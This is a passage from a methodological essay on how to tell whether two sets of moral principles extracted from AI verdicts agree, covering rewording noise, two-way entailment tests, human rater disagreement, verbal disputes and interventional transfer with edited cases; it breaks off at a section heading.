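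Weng and colleagues measured how often models change their verdicts when a safety policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Three people had to confirm that the meaning was the same in every rewrite they annotated. For four small models, rewording changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond the disagreement between identical runs. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% between identical runs, so subtracting this baseline removed most of the apparent effect.

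Moving exceptions from inside the rules to a section at the front was the most disruptive rewrite, or close to it, for three of the five models tested. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline. This is worrying for moral principles because they often depend on exceptions. By comparison, weakening "must not" to "should avoid", which does change a rule's force, changed at most 6.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline in any model.

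An excess of 10 points, as in the invented example, may therefore be only slightly more than rewording alone would produce. An evaluator can check this by paraphrasing *X*, having people confirm that the meaning is the same, and computing the excess between the two. A stronger interpreter may reduce the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier model in the study, showed no excess after equivalent rewrites, although it still changed 6.3% of its verdicts between identical runs.

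Taking the majority verdict from several runs also reduces noise, but it doesn't remove an interpreter's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but didn't bring them closer to human scores.

Using several interpreters helps more with that. Each one should apply both lists, because otherwise differences between the models get mixed up with differences between the lists. This would be a problem with the two equally accurate PRISM lists, since a different model applied each. Weng and colleagues found that equivalent rewrites changed different models' verdicts on mostly different cases. If several interpreters separate two lists on the same probes and in the same direction, the cause is therefore more likely to be the lists' content than a quirk of one model.

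Agreement among language models is weaker evidence because they may share habits, but people are not a perfect reference either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared graders on three Thai bar-exam questions under one official rubric. Agreement was 0.36 among the human examiners, where 1 is perfect, and 0.47 among the language models, even when they could not see the exam's model answer. The study recommends comparing models with several legitimate human readings instead of one average. For the promise example, that could mean applying A and B once with "harm" meaning only physical injury and once with it also covering distress, then reporting the agreement under each reading.

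## Mutual entailment judged by models and by people

Mutual entailment covers every possible case, while behavioural agreement covers only the cases an evaluator tried. But someone has to judge entailment, and both models and people often disagree about what follows from an ordinary sentence.

### Entailment between lists

In formal logic, one statement entails another if the second is true in every possible world in which the first is true. A list of moral principles entails another principle if the verdicts of anyone who judged every possible case in line with the whole list must also fit that principle. One list entails another if it entails every principle in the other.

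Two consistent lists, X and Y, can stand in these relations:

| Relation | X entails Y | Y entails X | Someone could accept both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent | yes | yes | yes |
| X is stronger | yes | no | yes |
| Independent | no | no | yes |
| Contradictory | no | no | no |

A list that contains both "Lying is always wrong" and "Lying to protect a friend is permissible" contradicts itself, so nobody's verdicts can fit it. By the definition, such a list entails every principle, including everything in the other list. An evaluator should therefore check each list for contradictions first. Extraction can easily produce contradictions because procedures like Inverse Constitutional AI test each principle separately.

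When testing whether one list entails a principle from the other, the premise has to be the whole list, because one run may produce two principles where another produces a single principle covering both. Suppose one run returns "Lying is wrong" and "Breaking promises is wrong", and another returns "Lying and breaking promises are wrong". The first two principles together entail the combined principle, though neither does alone. The combined principle also entails each of the separate ones, so the two lists are equivalent.

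Splitting the long principle at "and" would also work here, but it wouldn't help when the entailed principle has no "and". For example, "Killing is wrong in wartime" and "Killing is wrong in peacetime" together entail "Killing is wrong", though neither does alone.

### Two readings of the promise example

Whether one principle entails another depends on what it implies about acts that it doesn't condemn. Suppose first that a principle only states which acts are wrong. Let *P* mean that an act breaks a promise, *H* that it prevents serious harm, *G* that the promisee agrees and *W* that the act is wrong. The four sets then become

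$$A, B:\ P\wedge\neg H\rightarrow W\qquad C:\ P\wedge\neg G\rightarrow W\qquad D:\ P\rightarrow W$$

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". A and B share a formula because of the earlier convention that "grave" means "serious".

On this reading, a set entails another if it condemns everything that the other condemns. A and B both condemn cases 5 and 7, so they entail each other. D condemns all four broken promises and therefore entails A, but A doesn't entail D because it leaves cases 6 and 8 open. C condemns cases 5 and 6, so A and C are independent.

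Someone can accept both A and C by condemning cases 5, 6 and 7 and permitting a broken promise only if it prevents serious harm and the promisee agrees. On this reading, no set requires anyone to permit an act, so a person who condemned every act would satisfy them all, and no two sets can contradict each other.

Now suppose a set permits whatever it doesn't condemn. Then "if" becomes "if and only if" in each formula, so every set fixes a verdict on every case. Two sets either match on all cases or contradict each other.

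| Pair | A principle only states what is wrong | Whatever is not condemned is permitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | equivalent | equivalent |
| A and C | independent | contradictory (cases 6 and 7) |
| A and D | D is stronger | contradictory (cases 6 and 8) |
| C and D | D is stronger | contradictory (cases 7 and 8) |

If everything a list doesn't condemn is treated as permitted, a longer list can contradict it just by adding a rule. A list that contains only "Lying is wrong" permits theft, so it contradicts a list that contains both "Lying is wrong" and "Theft is wrong". The permission also has to come from the list as a whole. If each principle separately permitted whatever it didn't condemn, these two principles would contradict each other within one list.

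However, a set of only prohibitions cannot account for a verdict of "permissible", and four of the five observed verdicts in the promise example are "permissible".

### "Unless", "generally" and unstated exceptions

A reading between these two extremes depends on how people interpret the word "unless". Logic textbooks usually translate "wrong unless it prevents serious harm" as "if it does not prevent serious harm, it is wrong", which leaves open whether the act is wrong if it does. In conversation, people often take "unless" to also mean that the act is fine if it prevents serious harm.

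With the conversational meaning, A permits broken promises that prevent serious harm but has no bearing on theft. A then contradicts C and D, while a list about promises and a list about theft remain independent. This reading seems the most sensible for comparing extracted principles, but A should imply only that the broken promise doesn't make the act wrong. If somebody breaks a promise by stealing, the theft might still make it wrong.

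The word "generally" causes a different problem, because it allows exceptions. "Breaking a promise is generally wrong" doesn't settle any single case, since that case could be an exception. It also doesn't entail "Breaking a promise to a friend is generally wrong", since promises to friends might be the exceptions. Without "generally" in either sentence, the first would entail the second.

The word is also ambiguous. It could mean that most broken promises are wrong, or that a broken promise always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. The philosopher W. D. Ross called the second kind of rule a prima facie duty. Even if two runs returned the same sentence, it would be unclear whether they agreed.

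Many rules also have exceptions that nobody writes down. Most people who accept "Do not lie" would make an exception for a surprise party. "Breaking a promise is wrong" contradicts A if it has no exceptions, but is compatible with A if whoever wrote it assumed an exception for preventing serious harm. D rules out that exception by including "even if it prevents serious harm".

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, show how often an extra assumption can resolve an apparent contradiction. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" seems to conflict with her buying coffee every day, but she may be buying it for her coworkers. The researchers prompted 13 models to write one sentence reconciling each of 195 pairs of sentences that a judge model had labelled contradictory. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 63% of the pairs, as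 scored by the judge model.

The judge accepted only 2% to 6% of explanations that sounded relevant but explained nothing, so it wasn't simply accepting any extra sentence. However, Chan and colleagues chose pairs whose labels people disputed, so the 63% is probably higher than it would be for more obvious contradictions. Two people who checked 104 explanations agreed on only 76% of them.

The more unstated exceptions a judge reads into the rules, the fewer contradictions the judge will find between lists. One remedy is to have the extractor write out the exceptions to each rule, or "without exception" if there are none. But the extractor can only guess at exceptions that the verdicts never tested.

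### The two-way entailment test

The usual automated test comes from work on question answering. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) estimated how uncertain a model is about its answer by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups. Grouping by meaning keeps differences in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", from counting as uncertainty.

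Kuhn and colleagues grouped the answers with DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained on the MNLI dataset to classify sentence pairs. The classifier takes two answers, each together with the question, and labels the relation of the first to the second as "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". It then repeats this in the opposite direction. The answers count as equivalent only if both labels are "entailment".

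An entailment judge needs to see the question as well as the answers, because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris". A judge comparing moral principles also needs context, including whether actions a list doesn't condemn count as permitted.

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets, and the mutual entailment test matched their labels 92.7% of the time on one set and 95.3% on the other. When they sampled answers so randomly that many became nonsensical combinations of words, accuracy fell to 61%, based on 100 classifications.

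True equivalence is transitive, so if one sentence is equivalent to a second and the second to a third, the first is equivalent to the third. The grouping algorithm relies on this to save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group. But Kuhn and colleagues admit that the classifier's judgments need not be transitive, because it makes mistakes and sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. The groups can then depend on the order of the comparisons. They found no noticeable problem in practice, though the answers they grouped were mostly short and factual.

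Moral principles are more likely to be grouped inconsistently because they often contain words of degree. Suppose three runs permit breaking a promise to prevent "grave", "serious" and "significant" harm. A judge might treat "grave" and "serious" as equivalent, and "serious" and "significant", but not "grave" and "significant". If the algorithm starts with "serious", all three rules go in one group. If it starts with "grave" and then adds "serious", it compares "significant" only with "grave" and puts it in a separate group.

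*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a study of methods for measuring uncertainty, identifies a symmetric and transitive relation as the strongest assumption about meaning that any of these methods makes. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses a different grouping rule, which adds a claim to a group if it is equivalent to at least one member. This rule can link "grave" to "significant" through "serious", so the study breaks up large groups afterwards.

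To save time, the same procedure compares each claim only with the claims that have the most similar embeddings, which could skip a loose paraphrase such as A and B. Comparing two short lists requires neither groups nor shortcuts, because two lists of five principles need only ten checks, each testing whether one whole list entails a principle from the other. An evaluator with many runs should compare every pair of lists directly instead of inferring that two lists match because both match a third.

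### How well current models judge entailment

Current models are good at judging entailment when people agree on the answer. Chan and colleagues tested their 13 models on 1,599 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as right if it matched the most common label. The table gives accuracy on all pairs and on those where at least a given share of people chose the same label.

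| Model | All pairs | At least 70% agreed | At least 80% agreed | At least 90% agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43% | 52% | 59% | 70% |

The percentages imply that only 289 of the pairs reached 80% agreement and 57 reached 90%. A perfect score on 57 pairs is compatible with an error rate of about 5%, by the same calculation as for probe cases. The models also answered without reasoning first, so these figures may understate what they can do.

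Many of these pairs have no clear answer, so an accuracy of 75% on all pairs is better than it sounds. Among the 275 pairs that people most often called contradictions, an average of 62% of people chose that label, so a single person would often miss the most common label too. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 supposed errors by an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one. In one example, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same answer as the model.

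A bigger concern for moral principles is that the prompt defined entailment as the second sentence being "most likely true" given the first. Someone who thinks that breaking promises is wrong most likely thinks that lying is wrong too, so a judge could decide that the first principle entails the second, even though it doesn't on the strict definition. A better prompt would ask whether anyone could accept the entire list and still reject the principle.

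Errors also add up over a list. If a judge is right 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both directions right for 88% of pairs. For two lists of five principles, the chance that all ten checks are right is 54%. Reporting the share of principles that follow in each direction is therefore safer than reporting a single verdict of "equivalent". These two shares resemble precision and recall from best-match scoring, except that each principle is checked against the whole of the other list.

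Evidence from question answering is mixed. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and most errors involved long-winded refusals to answer. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small classifier on short answers and found that 8% of 200 merged pairs clearly should not have been merged. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a language model grouped answers by two-way entailment and matched human groupings on roughly 80% to 84% of pairs. Embeddings did almost as well, at 79% to 82%.

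That last result probably doesn't carry over to moral principles. Factual answers usually differ in a name or a date, while A and D differ in "unless" and "even if", which embeddings handle badly.

*Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) came closer to moral matters by using GPT-4o-mini to apply the two-way test to models' answers about vaccination, immigration and other contested topics. The test suits short principles better than these answers, which could run to hundreds of words. Two texts of that length rarely entail each other strictly, because each will contain some claim that the other lacks, so in practice the judge has to decide whether the main positions match.

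Using several models as judges helps detect noise, but their agreement doesn't prove them right. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), two Claude models agreed well on which outputs contained contradictions (kappa 0.78). They also agreed with an earlier panel of three models (kappas 0.83 and 0.86). But nobody had labelled the outputs by hand, so all the models could have made the same mistake.

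### Proof in both directions

Mathematics has a stricter standard for mutual entailment. Researchers who use language models to translate theorems into a formal language such as Lean can check whether a translation means the same as a reference version by having a program prove each from the other. Lean checks every step of the proofs, so no one has to trust a model's opinion about what follows from what.

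A successful proof settles the question, but a failed attempt doesn't, because the program may have missed a proof that exists. Also, if both versions are theorems, each follows trivially from the other, since either can be proved on its own. These tests therefore restrict the methods of proof so that the program can't prove the theorem from scratch.

The promise example is simple enough to meet this standard. D entails A because an act that breaks a promise without preventing serious harm is an act that breaks a promise. One counterexample, such as a person who permits case 6 and condemns case 5, is enough to show that A doesn't entail D. With three yes-or-no features, a computer can check every combination of verdicts.

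However, a proof applies to the formulas, not to the English sentences. A and B are provably equivalent only because we decided that "grave" means "serious". For longer principles, most of the disagreement would probably come from the translation into formulas, which a person or a model would still have to judge. Formalising at least requires the evaluator to write these decisions down, so that others can dispute them.

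### How often people disagree

If people agreed about entailment, an evaluator could check the models' judgments against theirs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether people agree by asking 50 people about each of 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets. The raters used a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. Removing unreliable raters and four pairs with too few ratings left an average of 39 ratings per pair.

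"Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences" tests whether disagreement between raters is just noise around one correct answer. For each pair of sentences, it fits one statistical model with a single peak and another that can have several, then checks which better predicts ten held-out ratings. Most pairs had a single peak, but for 20% the ratings had a substantial second peak, meaning raters fell into two camps. In one example, they disagreed about whether swatting something has to mean hitting it forcefully.

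A majority vote would hide such a split, and the majority can also change. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted their ratings into labels, and the most common label matched the original dataset's label for 65% to 79% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

In another experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. They judged single words, full sentences containing those words, or whether a sentence followed from a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain part of the increase, but there were also more signs of raters splitting into groups for sentences and paragraphs than for words. This is a problem for comparing principle sets, because the premise has to be the whole list, and ten principles are about as long as a paragraph.

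When raters disagree, sometimes only one answer is correct. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) attributes disagreement in its own data to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario, and notes that typically only one of the labels was correct. Raters can make the same mistake with moral principles. A rater who never thinks of a promisee who agrees to the promise being broken may conclude that C entails A. Showing that rater case 7, which is wrong under A but not under C, should settle the matter, but no case will settle a disagreement about whether "harm" includes embarrassment.

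Models don't reproduce the spread of human opinion well either. Madaan and colleagues compared the probability that models gave each label with the share of people who chose it. Larger models came closer, but they still differed from people much more than two groups of people differed from each other. A model's 70% confidence that one principle follows from another therefore isn't a good estimate of the share of people who would agree.

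### The 50% overlap estimate

The best-known figure for agreement between two constitutions comes from a comparison made by people. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic turned the results into a public constitution. Anthropic estimated "roughly 50% overlap in concepts and values" between this constitution and the one its staff had written for its Claude models.

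This figure is not a baseline for two extraction runs, because the constitutions did not come from the same verdicts. The public voted on general statements rather than judging cases, and Anthropic's staff drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two runs on one collection of verdicts should presumably overlap more, but we can't infer how much more from this estimate.

The figure also doesn't measure entailment. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both lists, with 75 public principles and 58 company ones. One rule about threatening or aggressive responses is identical in both. The rules about torture, slavery and cruelty share their concepts but are not equivalent. The public rule is to choose the response that "least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty", while the company rule is to choose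 the one that most discourages and opposes them. An answer that condemns torture beats one that doesn't mention it under the company rule, but the two tie under the public rule because neither endorses torture.

A single percentage also doesn't show which list is being compared against the other. Anthropic marked the public principles that overlap with its own, so the estimate may describe the share of the public list that the company list covers. The share of the company list that the public list covers could be quite different. The last fifteen company principles are mostly about an AI's own goals, power and identity or its danger to humanity, and only a few public principles address these topics.

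Merging principles can easily change their content. For example, Anthropic staff combined three public statements that an AI should not say racist or sexist things, should not encourage racism, and should not discriminate on race or sexual preference. The merged principle also favours the response that least encourages sexism, but encouraging sexism isn't in any of the three statements. An entailment check in both directions would have caught the addition, because the merged principle doesn't follow from the three statements together.

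Anthropic then trained a model on each constitution. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a test of stereotypes. Constitutions that overlap only partially can therefore produce similar models. However, Anthropic suspects that some public principles had little effect because few training prompts were relevant to them.

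### Verbal disputes

Raters may disagree about an entailment because they use a word differently. The philosopher David Chalmers (2011) proposed a test for this in *Verbal Disputes*. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a disagreement that they can state without it and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about substance. Otherwise, it is normally just about the word.

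Chalmers begins with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and the question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. If people stop using the phrase "go round", they have nothing left to disagree about, because they all agree that the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and never gets behind its back.

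Suppose two people apply A to someone who breaks a promise in order to spare a friend public humiliation. One thinks A permits this because humiliation is a serious harm, and the other thinks A condemns it because humiliation isn't a harm. If they can't use the word "harm", they have to ask whether breaking the promise for this reason is wrong. If both say it is permissible, they differed only about the word. If they still disagree, they have a real moral disagreement that was hard to see because they both accepted the wording of A.

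If we ban "wrong" in this test, the parties will probably turn to "ought not" or "impermissible", and if we ban those too, they may have no way to state a disagreement that still seems real. Chalmers allows for such bedrock disputes, where no more basic words are left. So it makes more sense to ban the descriptive words in a principle, such as "harm", "promise" or "serious", and keep the moral ones.

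Extracted principles have no author who can explain what a word meant, but an evaluator can have the extractor restate the rule without the word, using the original verdicts as a guide. The extractor might restate A's exception as covering death, injury and the loss of a home, and B's as covering only death and injury. That could be a real difference, or the extractor might have invented the details. Having it restate each rule several times would help distinguish these cases, since invented details should vary between attempts.

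### A proposed protocol for blind ratings

People could rate entailment between extracted lists more reliably if the procedure dealt with these problems in advance. The following protocol is a proposal, not an established method.

1. Write down how to read the lists: whether they permit what they don't condemn, what "unless" and "generally" mean, and which principle takes priority in a conflict.
2. Make one item for each principle, with that principle as the conclusion and the whole of the other list as the premise. Hide which run each list came from and whether both used the same verdicts. Shuffle the premises unless their order expresses priority.
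3. Mix in items with known answers. These should include a loose paraphrase such as A and B, a one-way entailment such as D and A, and an unrelated pair. Repeat a few items later to see how often raters agree with themselves.
4. Ask whether someone could accept the entire list and still reject the principle. A rater who answers yes has to describe a case on which that person would do so.
5. Show these cases to the raters who answered no, and let them reconsider. Keep both answers.
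6. If raters still split, ban the word that seems to divide them, restate the principles without it and put the new versions to fresh raters.
7. For each direction, report the share of raters who accepted each entailment.

Step 5 should correct mistakes caused by a failure of imagination and leave differences of interpretation for step 6. Raters might also change their answers because of a persuasive but irrelevant case, so their first answers are worth keeping.

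A small panel of raters can miss disagreement. If 70% of people would accept an entailment and 30% would reject it, five raters will be unanimous 17% of the time. Ten raters will be unanimous only 3% of the time, but two lists of five principles then require 100 ratings, plus the control items. That is affordable for a few pairs of lists but not for hundreds.

For larger comparisons, a model could do most of the rating after taking the same test. An evaluator would compare its answers on a sample of items with the share of people who gave each answer, then assign it only the kinds of item on which people mostly agree and leave the rest to people.

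## Editing a case to satisfy one set and checking the other

A random sample of probe cases may miss the few that separate two principle sets. A more directed method is to edit an existing case just enough to change the verdict under one set, then check whether the verdict under the other changes too. Skalnes and colleagues developed this idea for grading rubrics and call it interventional transfer.

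### The procedure

The method needs a question, a model's answer to it, and two rubrics for that question. The target rubric guides the edits to the answer, and the measuring rubric shows whether those edits also improve the answer by its own criteria.

1. A judge model marks each criterion of both rubrics as passed or failed by the answer.
2. The model that wrote the answer receives the target rubric and edits the answer so that it passes every criterion, or so that it fails every one. Its instructions are to change as little as possible. It doesn't see the measuring rubric.
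3. The judge marks the measuring rubric again, this time on the edited answer.
4. Count the measuring criteria that moved in the direction of the edit, and subtract those that moved the other way.
5. Divide by the number of measuring criteria that could have moved in the direction of the edit.

Let *T* be the target rubric, *M* the measuring rubric, *R* the answer and *R′* the edited answer. Write *c*(*R*) = 1 if the answer passes criterion *c* and 0 if it fails, and let *b* be 1 for edits that aim to pass and 0 for edits that aim to fail. For one question, the transfer is

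$$Q(T\to M)=\frac{|\{c\in M: c(R')=b\}|-|\{c\in M: c(R)=b\}|}{|\{c\in M: c(R)\neq b\}|}$$

For many questions, Skalnes and colleagues add up the numerators and the denominators separately, then divide.

Suppose the measuring rubric has ten criteria and the answer passes six. If an edit makes the answer pass two more but fail one it used to pass, the transfer is (7 − 6)/4, or 25%. If an edit in the other direction makes the answer fail four of the six, the transfer is 4/6, or 67%. Since the numerator is a net count, a transfer of zero can mean that no criterion changed result or that gains and losses cancelled out.

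### Results on health questions

Skalnes and colleagues used 105 questions from HealthBench, 15 from each of its seven themes. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged them by a majority of three votes. Each question had an expert rubric and one generated by each of Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Opus 5. An edit can target the expert rubric or a generated one, and it can go in either direction. Each of these four combinations is relevant to a different use of generated rubrics.

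| Edit the answer to | Measure with | What it indicates | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass the generated rubric | expert rubric | whether training on the generated rubric would improve answers | 11% for Opus 5, not clearly above zero for the others |
| pass the expert rubric | generated rubric | whether the generated rubric detects better answers | clearly above zero only for Qwen |
| fail the generated rubric | expert rubric | whether a drop in the generated score means a real decline | 55% to 70% |
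| fail the expert rubric | generated rubric | whether the generated rubric detects worse answers | 40% to 65% |

Edits that made answers worse under one rubric also made them worse under the other, but edits that improved answers under one mostly did not improve them under the other. Skalnes and colleagues found the same pattern with answers from most other models, but not Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. They conclude that, on this task, generated rubrics are mainly useful for detecting when quality declines.

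The size of the edits may explain part of this. Making an answer fail the generated rubric cut it to 42% of its original length on average, and making it fail the expert rubric cut it to 62%. An answer that has lost half its text will probably fail many criteria of any rubric for the same question. Edits that aimed to make an answer pass lengthened it and changed about 80 to 120 words, compared with about 280 to 340 for edits that aimed to make it fail.

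Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers for one criterion at a time, which changed the length much less. When they edited an answer to pass a generated criterion it had failed, its results on the expert criteria all stayed the same in 82% to 87% of cases, compared with 47% to 57% when they edited an answer to fail a generated criterion it had passed. The asymmetry therefore doesn't depend on cutting answers in half, though edits to make answers fail still changed about twice as many words as edits to make them pass.

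The asymmetry also appears within a single expert rubric. Edits that broke one criterion also broke at least one other 53% of the time, but edits that fixed one criterion fixed another only 29% of the time. Poor generated criteria therefore can't fully explain the asymmetry between rubrics.

The formula does not control for the effects of editing itself. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why it should. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the first figure is weak evidence of bias. The paper recommends comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. A paraphrase would be too mild a control for an edit that removes half of an answer, so deleting a similar amount at random would be a better test.

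### Older measures on the same questions

Skalnes and colleagues ran four older measures on the same questions. The first was the best-match F1, and the second was the rank correlation between two rubrics' scores for answers by eight models. The other two, from Dhole and Agichtein, used answers written by physicians. One correlated the rubrics' scores across questions, and the other counted how often a rubric scored the physician's answer above a deliberately bad one.

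All four gave every generator a middling score, between 0.3 and 0.75. Only three of the twelve comparisons between generators were statistically significant, and Qwen did worse in all three. Interventional transfer found four clear differences out of twelve and a fifth that was borderline, but which generator did better depended on the use. Opus 5 beat Qwen by 11 percentage points as a target for improving answers, and DeepSeek beat both by 10 points at detecting bad ones.

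The deliberately bad answers were a weak test. A model wrote them by following the rubric for an unrelated question, and even the expert rubrics preferred the physician's answer only about 60% of the time. When Skalnes and colleagues tried this method on eight models, the answers lost 9% to 37% of the expert criteria they had passed, compared with 55% to 70% when GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail a generated rubric.

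Correlation has a different weakness because strong models tend to do well on any sensible rubric, so scores on two rubrics can correlate highly even when their criteria differ. In an example with invented scores from Skalnes and colleagues, two rubrics have a rank correlation of 1.00 across questions and 0.95 across models, yet editing answers to pass one raises the score on the other by only 12.5 points.

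The F1 score depended heavily on the prompt that defined a match. For the same rubrics, it was about 0.5 when the prompt asked for a rating from 0 to 9, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to entail the other. Part of the difference probably comes from losing partial credit, since a rating of 5 adds 0.56 to the score but a failed entailment adds nothing.

In another prompt, they asked the judge whether two criteria "measure the same thing" and told it that opposite criteria do. That makes sense for finding out what a rubric covers, but it would not work for comparing moral principles, because "Breaking a promise is wrong" would match "Breaking a promise is permissible". Anyone who reports a matching score from a model should therefore include the exact prompt.

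Matching could also have revealed some of the asymmetry between passing and failing. The closest expert match averaged about 4.5 out of 9 for generated criteria that the answers already passed and about 3.5 for those they failed. A single F1 over all criteria does not show this difference.

### From answers to moral cases

The same procedure could work on moral principles if the editor changed a case instead of an answer, though nobody appears to have published a test of this. A case would pass a set if the set permits the act and fail if the set condemns it. The editor would start with cases on which the two sets agree and edit each one to change one set's verdict. Because a set gives only one verdict per case, the transfer would be the share of edited cases on which the other set's verdict also changes.

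Take a version of case 5 from the promise example, which all four sets condemn. Dana promised to help a friend move house, then stayed at home to watch television. Three small edits each change one feature:

| Edit | A and B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana never promised to help | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Dana was driving a badly injured neighbour to hospital | permissible | wrong | wrong |
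| The friend told Dana not to bother coming | wrong | permissible | wrong |

If D is the target, the editor has to remove the promise, because D allows no exceptions. That also satisfies A, so transfer from D to A is 100%. If A is the target, the editor can either remove the promise or add the injured neighbour. Transfer from A to D is 100% if the editor removes the promise, which also satisfies D, and 0% if the editor adds the neighbour. Both edits change one feature, so an instruction to change as little as possible allows either.

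Removing the promise from the case takes away what all four principles are about, so their verdicts change together whatever exceptions they contain. An evaluator can prevent this by telling the editor to keep the broken promise and change only the circumstances. The editor then cannot satisfy D and should report that the edit is impossible. That report is useful because it shows that D allows no excuse, whereas A and C each allow one.

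The result also depends on the starting case. Suppose the editor starts with an act that breaks no promise, then adds a broken promise so that D condemns it. If the act prevents no serious harm and nobody agreed to it, A also condemns the edited case. If the act prevents serious harm, A still permits it.

An evaluator should start from several cases, ask for several kinds of edit to each, and report how often each kind transfers. An average across all edits would depend on the mix of edits, just as behavioural agreement depends on the mix of probes. If two sets are equivalent, every edit should transfer apart from noise, so a kind of edit that repeatedly fails to transfer is good evidence that the sets differ.

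### Finding the edit that separates two sets

One can compute a revealing edit instead of hoping that an editor picks one. The closest published work, *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), does this for law. Nine language models turned each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions, and another model matched the conditions across trees. A solver then listed the smallest combinations of conditions on which two trees give opposite results, and a language model turned selected combinations into short stories for lawyers to examine.

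If we count an act as permitted unless a set forbids it, the only such combination for A and D is a broken promise that prevents serious harm. Consent isn't part of the combination because it makes no difference. A and C have two such combinations, cases 6 and 7. The editor can use each combination to decide which features to change and which to leave alone.

Vernie and Grabmair found that trees with closely matching structure still gave different answers in many cases. Some of these differences reflected real legal controversies. For example, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits using biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement, and legal commentators also disagree about this.

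However, the solver can only compare conditions that the matching step has paired. Vernie and Grabmair chose the matching model because it gave consistent results, and they acknowledge that it could be consistently wrong.

### Edits that change too much

A tiny edit can completely change the moral meaning of a case. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives the example of a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which becomes "to shave him" when one letter is changed. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of whether an edit is morally minimal.

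Editors may also make unrequested changes. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a model changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back. The final question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". In a moral case, adding a word like "annoyingly" could make someone's motives look worse.

Changes of this kind can affect many verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used a model to edit 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which was within the range of variation when the same model judged the same dilemma repeatedly. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. If an editor adds a prevented harm and also switches from "I" to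 "she", the switch alone may change the verdict.

Good instructions and checks help prevent unintended changes. Two people reviewed 100 of the edited dilemmas and agreed that all kept the central conflict; 94% passed every check for unintended changes and natural wording. Edits of similar length with no moral relevance could serve as a control.

The interpreter also needs checking, because one that misses an edit that changes people's moral judgment would show no transfer between any two sets. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* gives an example in which a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves is changed to one who pays them off before buying food for their children. People's average rating of the behaviour fell from 2.56 to −0.32, but a GPT model's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

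Judges can overlook changes in the rules too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed grading criteria on HealthBench. The judge correctly reversed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. An edited case should therefore count only if the interpreter's verdict under the target set changed.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an added harm may sway the interpreter regardless of the principles it is given. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, without giving them any principles, on moral dilemmas with and without a clause stating the benefit of breaking a rule, such as preventing deaths. The clause made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. An interpreter could therefore permit Dana's trip to the hospital under D because of its own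 opinion, which would look like transfer from A to D. Running the same edited case with an empty set of principles would help to reveal this.

### Implausible cases and the choice of editor

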